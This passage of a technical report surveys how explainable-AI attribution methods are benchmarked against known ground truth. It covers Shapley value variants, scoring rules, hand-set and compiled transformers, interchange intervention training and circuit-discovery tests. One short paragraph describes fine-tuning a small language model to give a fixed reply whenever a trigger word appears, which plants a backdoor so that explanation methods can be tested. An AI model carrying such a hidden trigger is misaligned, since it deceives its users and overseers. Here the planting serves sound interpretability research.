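| What could someone change in order to change $Y$? | Causes of the target | Nothing |
| Does the output tend to differ between cases with different $X_2$? | Association with the output | No |

A regulator might ask the last question about a protected attribute such as sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model with a nonzero weight on such an attribute may be using it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature, which makes the output less dependent on the attribute. A regulator who looked only at the weight could order the company to delete the attribute, which could make the model's decisions more unequal.

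The second and fourth questions are easy to confuse in the case of rejected loan applications. A counterfactual explanation may be right that a higher value in one field would have led to approval, but raising that value might not make the applicant more likely to repay. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, distinguish between explaining the gap between a prediction and a reference prediction and explaining the effect of an action on the real outcome.

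A test of faithfulness should score a method against the model's function, because faithfulness is agreement with what determines the output. A method that credits $X_2$ in Example B passes that test. It fails a test of whether its scores reveal information about the target, which may be the only test that matters to a scientist. Both tests are legitimate, but a benchmark that uses one should not present its results as evidence about the other. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explicitly define the associated features and the influential features as separate sets and score methods only against the associated features.

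### Shapley values for one room

The same disagreement recurs inside the most widely used family of attribution methods. For $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over the sets that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The two usual ways to fill in the unknown features are

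$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features. The *interventional* version intervenes on the input by drawing the remaining features from their usual distribution, regardless of the known values. The *conditional* version, which some papers call observational, draws them from cases that match the known values.

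Suppose a model computes "key present and lever up", and in one room the key is present, the lever is up and the lamp is lit. The model outputs 1 for this room and 0.25 on average over all rooms. The versions differ only when the lamp is known and the lever is not.

| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Key | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lever | 0.50 | 0.50 |
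| Lamp | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Key and lever | 1 | 1 |
| Key and lamp | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Lever and lamp | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

With three features, a feature comes first in a third of the orderings and last in another third. In the rest it comes second, half the time after each of the other two. The lamp's conditional value is therefore

$$\tfrac13(0.45-0.25) + \tfrac16(0.90-0.50) + \tfrac16(0.50-0.50) + \tfrac13(1-1) \approx 0.133.$$

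The same sum gives about 0.408 for the key and 0.208 for the lever. The interventional values are 0.375 for the key, 0.375 for the lever and 0 for the lamp. Both sets add up to 0.75, the difference between this output and the average. The conditional version gives the lamp credit because a lit lamp usually means that the lever is up. The lever's value is lower than in the interventional version by the sum of the lamp's credit and the key's small gain.

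Janzing and colleagues object to this behaviour. In their example, a model outputs $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. If both are 0 or 1 with equal probability and the input is 1, each feature gets a conditional value of 0.25, even though the model ignores $x_2$. The interventional values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data.

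Conditioning on the data does not solve the suppressor problem either. In Example B, suppose $X_2$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. For the case above, the conditional values are about 0.27 for $X_1$ and 0.73 for $X_2$, so the unrelated feature still gets most of the credit.

The name "interventional" can also be confusing, because the version with that name ignores causal links between features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the word "causal" only for a version that takes those links into account. In this report's terms, the causal version intervenes on the world, where setting the lever by hand usually changes the lamp too, but setting the lamp doesn't change the lever. The two versions give different results for the model that has learned the shortcut "key present and lamp lit".

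| Model | Version | Key | Lever | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and lever | Interventional | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Key and lever | Conditional | 0.408 | 0.208 | 0.133 |
| Key and lever | Causal | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Key and lamp | Interventional | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Key and lamp | Conditional | 0.408 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Key and lamp | Causal | 0.408 | 0.133 | 0.208 |

The shortcut model never reads the lever, so the interventional version gives the lever zero. The causal version gives it 0.133 because raising the lever in the world usually lights the lamp, which the model does read. Someone checking for shortcuts would want the interventional answer, while someone in the room trying to change the model's prediction might want the causal one.

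Researchers still disagree about the correct attribution even when the full graph is known. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a feature $X_1$ that affects both $X_2$ and the output. They object that the causal version forces $X_2$ to its observed value even when $X_1$, which helped produce that value, is still unknown. Their method assigns credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features.

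Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and they ran an experiment for each side. For the first, they trained a linear model to predict loan defaults. They then took each applicant's features in order of their Shapley values and replaced them one by one with the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because the interventional value of a feature in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average,

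$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the output changes when the average replaces the feature.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real activity measurements for 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, which may include a true cause. Conditional values return some of the credit to the dropped genes. This improves the ranking when it is scored against the causes of the drug response, but it is an error when scored against the model's function, because the model gives those genes zero weight.

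*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. In a generated test, both versions can at least be computed exactly. On real data, the conditional version requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, so a poor result may reflect a bad estimate. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues built the benchmark in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) from known distributions partly to avoid this problem. But the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so exact values are practical only for tasks with few features.

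### Scoring rules

The simplest rule is the *share of attribution* on the right features, which is the sum of the absolute values of the reference features' scores divided by the same sum for all features. In Example B the scores were −2 and 3. The share is 2/5 if the reference is the features associated with $Y$, and 1 if it is the features in the function. It is 0 if the reference is the causes of $Y$, since there are none. A published score therefore means little unless the reader knows which reference was used.

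Other rules compare sets, so the experimenter has to turn the scores into a list of highlighted features, for instance by taking the top two or everything above a threshold. If $A$ is the highlighted set and $R$ the reference, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

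Precision falls when a method highlights wrong features, and recall falls when it misses correct ones. *Intersection over union*, $|A \cap R| / |A \cup R|$, falls in both cases and is the usual measure for image regions.

The choice of threshold can change the score. For the model that uses the key and the lever, those two features have the highest conditional Shapley values, so selecting the top two features gives a score of 1 under every one of these rules. A threshold of 0.1 also selects the lamp, which leaves recall at 1 but lowers precision and intersection over union to 0.67 and F1 to 0.8.

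The AUROC avoids the need for a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right feature scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Wilming and colleagues used it in their image benchmark, together with the precision at a threshold that excludes at least 90% of the wrong pixels. They added precision because a model may need only some of the associated pixels, and a method is then not wrong to leave out the others. Under their definition, high scores on unrelated pixels are always wrong.

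When the reference is a list of numbers, the experimenter can compare sizes or orderings. *Rank correlation* compares only the order of the features. Liu and colleagues use the ordinary correlation with the true Shapley values, which also reflects the spacing between values but ignores their overall scale. In the room, the conditional and interventional values have a correlation of 0.71, so a method that computed one version perfectly would score only 0.71 against the other.

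Liu and colleagues also offer a "faithfulness" score, the correlation between the scores a method gives the features and the change in output when each feature in turn becomes unknown. Computing it requires the same decision about how to treat unknown features. In the room, making the lever unknown changes the output by 0.5 under the interventional version but by only 0.1 under the conditional one, because the lever's state can be inferred from the lit lamp.

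Average error can reveal differences between methods that don't show up in rankings. Georgiades and Varnava simulated people who could each take three actions, with known effects, and scored methods on how well they divided the total effect among the actions. Their method identified the most important action for 80% of people, and a crude alternative that gave everyone the same average scores did so for 76%. But the crude method's average error was twice as large, at 0.213 against 0.107.

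### What a score has to beat

These numbers need to be compared with a baseline. Random scores for the three features in the room put two thirds of the attribution on any given pair on average, so a share of 0.67 there is no better than chance. In an image where the right region covers 5% of the pixels, the same share would be well above chance. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the average importance inside the region by the average over the whole image. A result of 1 means that the region's pixels get the same importance on average as the whole image, and 4 means that they get four times as much.

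Random scores are easy to beat, and a better baseline uses patterns in the data without using the model. When Flaxman and colleagues tested their method's estimates of causal effects, they included a baseline that doubles each feature's correlation with the target. Across their eleven families of generated tasks, the baseline's estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.60 to 0.86, compared with 0.74 to 0.99 for their own method.

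For images, the equivalent is an edge detector, a simple filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness. It highlights any sharply drawn object, regardless of what the network has learned. Clark and colleagues compared five attribution methods with an edge detector and the raw image, and found that the methods' maps looked much like the edge detector's.

We can use the room to expose a baseline of this kind. One such baseline scores each feature by its association with the door, which was 0.50 for both the key and the lever and 0.40 for the lamp. For each model, the reference is the two features that its function depends on.

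| Explanation | Share, key-and-lever model | Share, key-and-lamp model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Association with the door | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Random scores (average) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Interventional values score perfectly by definition, because they always assign zero to a feature that the function ignores. The test can still catch errors in an approximation such as KernelSHAP. The association baseline does little better than chance on this rule, but by the top-two rule it would score a perfect 1 on the first model, even though it never uses the model. On the second model it would pick the key and the lever again and get only half the answer right. Scoring a method on two models that solve the same task in different ways takes little extra work and guards against this error, because an explanation that ignores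 the model cannot be right about both.

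## Making sure that the model uses the intended causes

Because the causal graph does not determine what a trained model computes, an experimenter has to find out which rule the model learned. In the room, the model that uses the shortcut "key present and lamp lit" is right 95% of the time, so an experimenter could easily mistake it for a good model that makes a few mistakes.

Setting the lamp at random exposes the shortcut. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the lamp is lit, and the program renders each room afresh. In the half of the rooms without a key, the shortcut model still correctly predicts a shut door. In the other half, the lamp now matches the lever only half the time, so the model's accuracy falls to

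$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

A model that follows the intended rule stays at 100%, because the lamp has no effect on the door.

If the lamp always matched the lever in the training data, both rules would be 100% accurate on any number of rooms from the same source. A third rule, "key present, and either lever up or lamp lit", would be too. Telling the rules apart requires an intervention, such as setting the lamp at random. The third rule would then be right 87.5% of the time, because it fails only when the key is present, the lever is down and the lamp is lit.

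### Equally accurate models that use different features

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the *Rashomon effect*, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for cases where many models of the same type are equally accurate but rely on different information.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a network trained on just two images, one for each class. The first image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The second has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. The researchers then split each image into two halves, one containing only the central object and the other only the edge object. Accuracy was still 100% on the edge objects but fell to 50%, chance level for two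 classes, on the central ones. They conclude that the network did not use the central objects, although a central object could still have shifted the output slightly without changing the predicted class. A saliency map that highlighted both objects would match the designer's intention but misdescribe the network.

Two training images are consistent with an unusually large number of rules. A bigger dataset excludes more of them only if it breaks the correlation between the intended feature and the shortcut. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every foreground appeared equally often with every background, and in the imbalanced version, certain pairs were more common. They trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, on each version and applied three attribution methods. The methods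 placed about 95% of the attribution on the foreground object for balanced data, but only about half for imbalanced data, even though the network's average accuracy was higher on the imbalanced data (93% against 86%).

The methods were the same in both cases, so the drop probably occurred because the network had learned to use the background. A benchmark that always took the object as its reference would have counted the drop as an error in the methods. The results for a vision transformer, another type of image network, are harder to interpret. Even with balanced data, the methods placed only 68% to 71% of the attribution on the object. Lee and colleagues suggest that this type of network is freer to use irrelevant patches of the image. Without an independent check, though, nobody can tell how much of the remaining attribution, roughly 30%, is an error in the explanations and how much accurately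 describes the network.

### Checking a trained model and measuring what it uses

The simplest remedy is to train a model in the usual way and then test it with interventions, as Kim and colleagues did with their box pictures. If the room is represented as a table row, the model has only eight possible inputs, so running it on all eight shows exactly what function it computes. There are far too many possible pictures to test them all, so the experimenter can only sample some, such as pairs that differ in one object.

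This kind of check shows which objects affect the prediction, but not which parts of an object matter. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a network might recognise a square by its whole area, its straight sides or just its corners. If it used the corners, a correct map would score badly against a reference that covered the whole square. The check is therefore better suited to scoring explanations by object than by pixel. If the check fails, the experimenter has to change the data and train another model.

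Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid the need for the model to learn the intended causes. They complain that several earlier benchmarks for tables define the importance of each feature independently of the model, so the reference may not describe what the model does. Their solution is to calculate the reference from the model under test:

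$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the original input, $x \setminus S_j$ is the input with part $S_j$ removed, and $g_j$ is the importance of that part.

The approach comes from FunnyBirds, an earlier set of computer-drawn birds whose class depends on their combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail. To measure how important the wings are, the program removes them and restores the background behind them. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the model was trained on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the method to silhouettes of the birds, to sequences of numbers that trace each bird's outline, and to tables. Their classifier for the outlines had an F1 score of only 0.63, but the reference was still valid because it describes whatever the classifier had learned.

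The choice of intervention still matters. For tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range. On their similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the plain gradient scored 0.98, LIME 0.56, KernelSHAP 0.60 and integrated gradients 0.64. The gradient had a large advantage because the effect of a tiny step is almost the same as a gradient. Integrated gradients instead measured the change from a baseline of zero. With silhouettes, where the intervention removes a whole part of the bird, no method averaged more than 0.38. With outlines, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and averages the effects, scored highest at 0.52, while KernelSHAP scored 0.007.

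Removing one part at a time can also miss causes that substitute for each other. Suppose a model predicts that a door will open if the key is present and either the lever is up or the lamp is lit. In a room where all three conditions hold, lowering the lever alone doesn't change the prediction, and neither does switching off the lamp alone. Both get an importance of zero, even though the model would predict that the door stays shut if both changes were made together. To catch such cases, the experimenter also has to intervene on combinations of parts, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

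### Setting the weights by hand

Another remedy is to write the network instead of training it. For the room, a single artificial neuron is enough:

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}(K + L + 0 \times C - 1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 when the key is present and the lever is up, and 0 otherwise. The lamp has a weight of exactly zero, so it can't affect the output whatever the data look like.

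Zhang and colleagues use the same principle for a larger task. Each image contains four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. Its first layers recognise exact colours. For a pixel with red, green and blue values $r$, $g$ and $b$, the detector for one target colour is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big),$$

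where each $I$ is a small group of neurons that outputs 1 if the value is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers add up the detections for each colour, and the largest total wins.

In the reference explanation, every pixel of the winning colour gets 1, every pixel of a losing colour gets −1 and the background gets 0. Zhang and colleagues calculate precision and recall from the sizes of the attributions, so they don't have to choose which pixels count as highlighted. A method fails the test if its F1 score is below 0.5.

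| Method | Setting | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | All relevant pixels, ignoring the sign | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive and negative pixels scored separately | Fail on both |
| LIME | Image divided into regions by SAM | Pass (also at 0.6) |
| LIME | Regions from Quickshift | Pass (but fail at 0.6) |
| LIME | Regions from Felzenszwalb's method | Fail |
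| Integrated gradients and Occlusion | Baseline is the true background colour | Pass |
| Integrated gradients and Occlusion | Baseline is black | Fail |

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time with a baseline colour and records the change in the output. The two baselines in the table, the true background (20 in all three colour channels, on a scale from 0 to 255) and black (0), look almost the same to a person. But Zhang and colleagues had programmed the network to behave erratically when it received a colour outside its list, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs, and black was not on the list. Many people use black as the default baseline, and nobody knows which baseline is correct for a trained network, so the failures in the table may be closer to ordinary practice than the passes.

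These results also depend heavily on settings that are separate from a method's basic idea. Whether LIME passes depends on the algorithm that divides the image into regions. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were close to perfect on nearly every image in a simpler task with white pixels on a black background, where black is the right baseline. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for good settings for existing methods instead of proposing more new methods.

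Even with known weights, the reference involves choices. The network converts its pixel counts into probabilities with the softmax function, which greatly magnifies differences. If three colours have 100, 90 and 50 pixels, an extra pixel of the second colour lowers the first colour's probability far more than an extra pixel of the third. The reference gives both pixels the same value of −1, so it correctly describes how the network counts but simplifies how the counts affect the final probability.

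Lee and colleagues set network weights by hand for many small tasks, which they compare to unit tests that each check one function of a program. One of their networks computes a weighted sum, another has features that cancel each other, and others compute logical rules such as AND and OR. In one case, an input of zero carries meaning, as a heart rate of zero does. Methods that multiply each input by a gradient fail here because they always assign zero importance to an input of zero.

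One of these tests revealed a fault in Captum, a popular library for attribution methods. In this task, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the probabilities and should receive no attribution. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-set networks. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place. The error fell to zero when they followed the original design. On ordinary trained networks, the faulty version's error was only 0.002, so a test on those alone would probably have missed the problem.

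### Compiling a program into a transformer

Setting weights one by one becomes impractical for a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models. Its two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. All layers read from and add to a shared memory called the *residual stream*.

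Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to these two kinds of layer. For example, one program calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it first marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

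1. Turn the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each node could take.
3. Translate each node into a block of the network. Marking the letters becomes an MLP, and averaging over positions becomes an attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
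6. Convert the result into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

The experimenter knows what every component of a compiled model does, as well as which inputs matter. These models are therefore suitable for testing accounts of internal components. A picture or table with a known causal graph is not enough for this on its own.

The drawback is that compiled models are unusually simple in structure. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Trained networks commonly represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. A method that marked every component with a nonzero output might do well on a compiled model and be useless on a trained one.

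Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They trained a projection into fewer dimensions, penalizing changes to the final output or to any layer's output. The letter-counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing performance. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the originals, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical in direction. The compiled model had stored each number's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, whereas the compressed model appeared to store it as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly.

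### Training a network to match a causal graph

Training can produce more natural weights if it also controls the network's internal structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic technique, *interchange intervention training*. The experimenter pairs each variable in a causal model with a part of the network. An *interchange intervention* then runs the network on two inputs, copies one part's value from the first run into the second, and compares the output with the causal model's output after the same swap.

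Their worked example has the same rule as the door. With the key and the lever as inputs, the network has two internal units,

$$h_1 = 0.45K + 0.05L, \qquad h_2 = 0.05K + 0.50L,$$

and predicts an open door if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The first unit should represent the key and the second the lever.

Two rooms can test this. In the first, the key is present, the lever is down, and $h_1 = 0.45$. In the second, the key is absent, the lever is up, and $h_2 = 0.50$. Copying $h_1$ from the first room into the second should combine a present key with a raised lever, so the door should open. But $h_1 + h_2$ is only 0.95, which is below 1, so the network predicts a shut door. When a room actually has both the key and a raised lever, the sum exceeds 1 only because each unit also depends slightly on the other input.

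There are 32 such swaps, one for each unit and each ordered pair of inputs. The network matched the causal model on only 26 of them, despite its perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs. After a single training step that penalised one of the wrong outputs, it matched on all 32. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this training reaches a loss of zero over all pairs, the causal model correctly describes the effect of every swap. For larger networks, experimenters can usually use only a random sample of pairs.

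This guarantee covers only the parts that the experimenter has paired with a variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, show that the remaining parts can still influence the output, and they add a further penalty to prevent it. For each pair of inputs, their stricter training makes three adjustments:

1. It swaps a part that has a matching variable, and penalises the network if its output differs from that of the causal model after the same swap.
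2. It swaps a part that has no matching variable, and penalises the network if the output is no longer the correct answer for the original input.
3. It runs the network without any swap, and penalises wrong answers as in normal training.

Gupta and colleagues used this method to build 86 small transformers, most of them with compiled programs as the causal models. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor. They checked the 16 main models by swapping each component's value in turn and counting how often the output changed. Components outside the intended mechanism almost never affected the output, and the most influential of them changed it in 9% of cases. With the original, less strict training, several such components had large effects.

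Neither kind of training by itself solves the problem of the lamp. If the lamp always matched the lever in the training data, a network could compute its internal "lever" variable from the lamp. Every swap would still give the right result, because the copied value would always be correct. The experimenter also has to include rooms in which the lamp and the lever vary independently.

The result also depends on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping in values from other inputs, some components outside the intended mechanism had large effects. In one model, half of them changed the output in at least 75% of cases. This is probably because the stricter training still allows a component to add a constant to the output. Swapping values between inputs preserves that constant, but setting the component to zero removes it. They acknowledge that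 the intended mechanisms may not be entirely accurate, but add that many researchers consider setting components to zero unreliable. Beyond this benchmark, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the choice between such replacements can reverse the ranking of methods.

Experimenters can also plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a language model, without controlling its internal structure. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared. For a version that responded more reliably, an explanation method that removes one word at a time attributed the reply entirely to the trigger. For the less reliable version, it attributed only 8% to the trigger. Part of that gap may come from the model rather than the explanation method, since the trigger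 is the correct explanation only if the fine-tuning worked.

### Tests of methods that find and explain circuits

The 86 transformers can be used to score methods that search for a *circuit*, the set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers had previously tested these methods mainly against circuits worked out by hand. Gupta and colleagues examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit is supposed to explain how the model completes sentences with the right person's name. They found that some components outside the circuit affected the output more than some inside it. One MLP that the original analysis had not studied changed the output in 99.9% of cases.

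They compared five search methods on the 16 main models, using the AUROC for the connections each method selected. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. *Subnetwork probing* learns which components it can switch off. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), whereas an earlier comparison on hand-found circuits had shown no clear difference between them. ACDC also beat a version of subnetwork probing that works on connections, and *edge attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. A variant of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC.

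This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the models. They noticed that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because each model was trained until every sampled swap gave the right answer. Such small gradients would put methods that rely on plain gradients at a disadvantage, though the strong result for the integrated-gradients variant suggests that they do not affect all gradient methods equally.

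*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of the same transformers to test whether language-model agents could explain the components of a circuit when given the correct circuit. The agents could run code, form a hypothesis about each component and test it by intervention. Khan and colleagues used the original programs to label each of the 163 components with one of five roles. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right role for 79% of them, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. Describing the components in writing was harder, and no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses, and more of their failures came from incomplete tests, code errors or hypotheses they never resolved.

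Khan and colleagues left out the GPT-2 circuit because an agent might remember published descriptions of it. Avoiding this problem is another advantage of generated mechanisms, as long as the answers stay out of the agents' training data.

### Whether artificial models resemble ordinary ones

The obvious objection to these remedies is that nobody uses such models in practice. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, even though one of their designs has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of their transformers, unlike those of compiled models, were distributed much like the weights of normally trained ones. But each of their transformers is tiny and carries out a single algorithm, whereas a language model handles many tasks at once.

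One common reply is that the tests are a minimum requirement. Lindner and colleagues make this argument for compiled models, and Gupta and colleagues expect that a method that can't find circuits in their small transformers won't find them in the most advanced language models. On this view, failing a test is serious even though passing one proves little. The argument is sound when a method's proponents claim it works for every model of a given type, because one counterexample refutes that claim.

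However, a method that fails on an artificial model does not always fail on trained ones. Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on hand-set networks and on trained networks with three hidden layers. The table gives the average squared error of three methods, so lower is better. The third, Shapley value sampling, estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features.

| Task | Network | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | Shapley value sampling |
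|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Hand-set | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Weighted sum | Trained | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Features that cancel | Hand-set | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| Features that cancel | Trained | 0.060 | 0.574 | 0.068 |
| Logical AND | Hand-set | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Logical AND | Trained | 0.044 | 0.187 | 0.045 |

With features that cancel, integrated gradients did almost three times worse on the hand-set networks than on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to their way of building the cancellation, which switches neurons off completely and leaves no gradient to measure. They suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so that some of the signal survives. The hand-set result alone would therefore make the method look worse than it is on trained networks. Hand-set networks can also make it look better, since with logical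 AND it had no error on them and a small error on the trained networks.

The trained networks only approximate the intended function, and the one for cancelling features made noticeable prediction errors, so part of the measured error may come from the network rather than the explanation. Because it is hard to combine exact knowledge of the mechanism with a natural training process, it makes sense to test both hand-set and trained networks and to look for the cause when the results disagree. For DeepLIFT, the cause was a software fault that matters for any network, while for cancelling features it may have been mostly a peculiarity of the hand-set network.

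Khan and colleagues also tried their agents on ten components of Llama-3-8B, a normally trained language model. Earlier researchers had analysed how these components help the model add three numbers. The agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly, and the one with GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. These results suggest that the approach can work outside artificial networks. But the reference was the earlier analysis, so a disagreement could mean that either the agent or the analysis was wrong.

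## What the scores show for images, tables and networks

Most published scores come from models that experimenters trained in the usual way on generated data, since hand-set networks exist for only a few small tasks. The benchmarks differ in the task, in what counts as the correct explanation, and in how closely anyone checked the model, and any of these differences can make a method look good or bad.

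### Simple and conditional rules

The SMERF benchmark, which has a letter and two boxes on a black background, uses the same objects for every rule. Kim and colleagues used seven rules and checked each trained network on every group of images, as they did for the both-boxes rule.

| Rule | The label is 1 if |
|---|---|
| Large box | The large box is present |
| Letter | The letter is B |
| Both boxes | Both boxes are present |
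| Conditional 1 | With a small box: the large box is present too. Without: the letter is B |
| Conditional 2 | With a large box: the small box is present too. Without: the letter is B |
| Conditional 3 | With a small box: the letter is B. Without: the large box is present |
| Conditional 4 | With a large box: the letter is B. Without: the small box is present |

For rules that depend on the letter, Kim and colleagues left out combinations where the rule gives no result, so those rules have eight or ten groups instead of twelve. The conditional rules imitate a network that relies on a shortcut only some of the time. For example, the network might rely on a glove when the picture includes a hitter and on the bat itself otherwise.

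Besides intersection over union, the scores include the share of attribution on the relevant objects and the share on the irrelevant ones. A method succeeds in a group if the relevant objects get more than half of the attribution. It fails outright if the irrelevant objects get more than the relevant ones.

Under the two rules that involve a single object, most of the ten methods scored above the halfway mark on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeConvNet did not. Even under these rules, adding an irrelevant object drew attribution away from the relevant one, although the network's rule had not changed. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded in every group that contained both kinds of object.

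Scores fell for every method under the five more complex rules. The best methods' average scores barely reached the midpoint of the scale. Only a version of LRP succeeded in every group under any of these rules, and it did so only for the both-boxes rule. Integrated gradients highlighted almost every object in the picture whichever rule the network had learned, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. Kim and colleagues found the same drop with two larger networks and with networks trained to resist small changes designed to fool them.

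Part of the drop may come from the reference. Under the rule "conditional 2", a picture with the letter A and a large box but no small box has the label 0. According to the reference, a map of this picture should highlight the large box and avoid the letter. But removing the large box leaves the label at 0, because the A then decides it. Changing the letter to B also leaves it at 0. Doing both changes the label, so a method could reasonably divide the credit between the box and the letter. Under this rule, all the methods clearly failed in groups with a large box, while most succeeded when the small box was the only box. The both-boxes rule has no such ambiguity when both boxes are present, but almost every method still failed in at least one group there.

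### Shapes hidden in noise

Objects are easy to pick out against a black background. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) instead hides them in three kinds of background: independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise, and grey-scale photographs. The objects are tetrominoes, which are made of four square blocks, shaped like a T or an L. There are four tasks, each with two classes.

| Task | Difference between the classes |
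|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background's brightness instead of adding to it |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L in any position, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes always appear; either both have the same sign (lighter or darker) or they have opposite signs |

Smoothed noise creates suppressor variables. A background pixel just outside a shape has nearly the same noise as a pixel inside it, so a network can use the outer pixel to estimate the noise and subtract it.

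The reference consists of the pixels tied to the class. In the two tasks with fixed positions, it includes both positions, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. Kim and colleagues made the opposite choice for missing boxes. The XOR task works like the hallway light with two switches, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes' pixels as correct, because the task is built so that together they determine the class.

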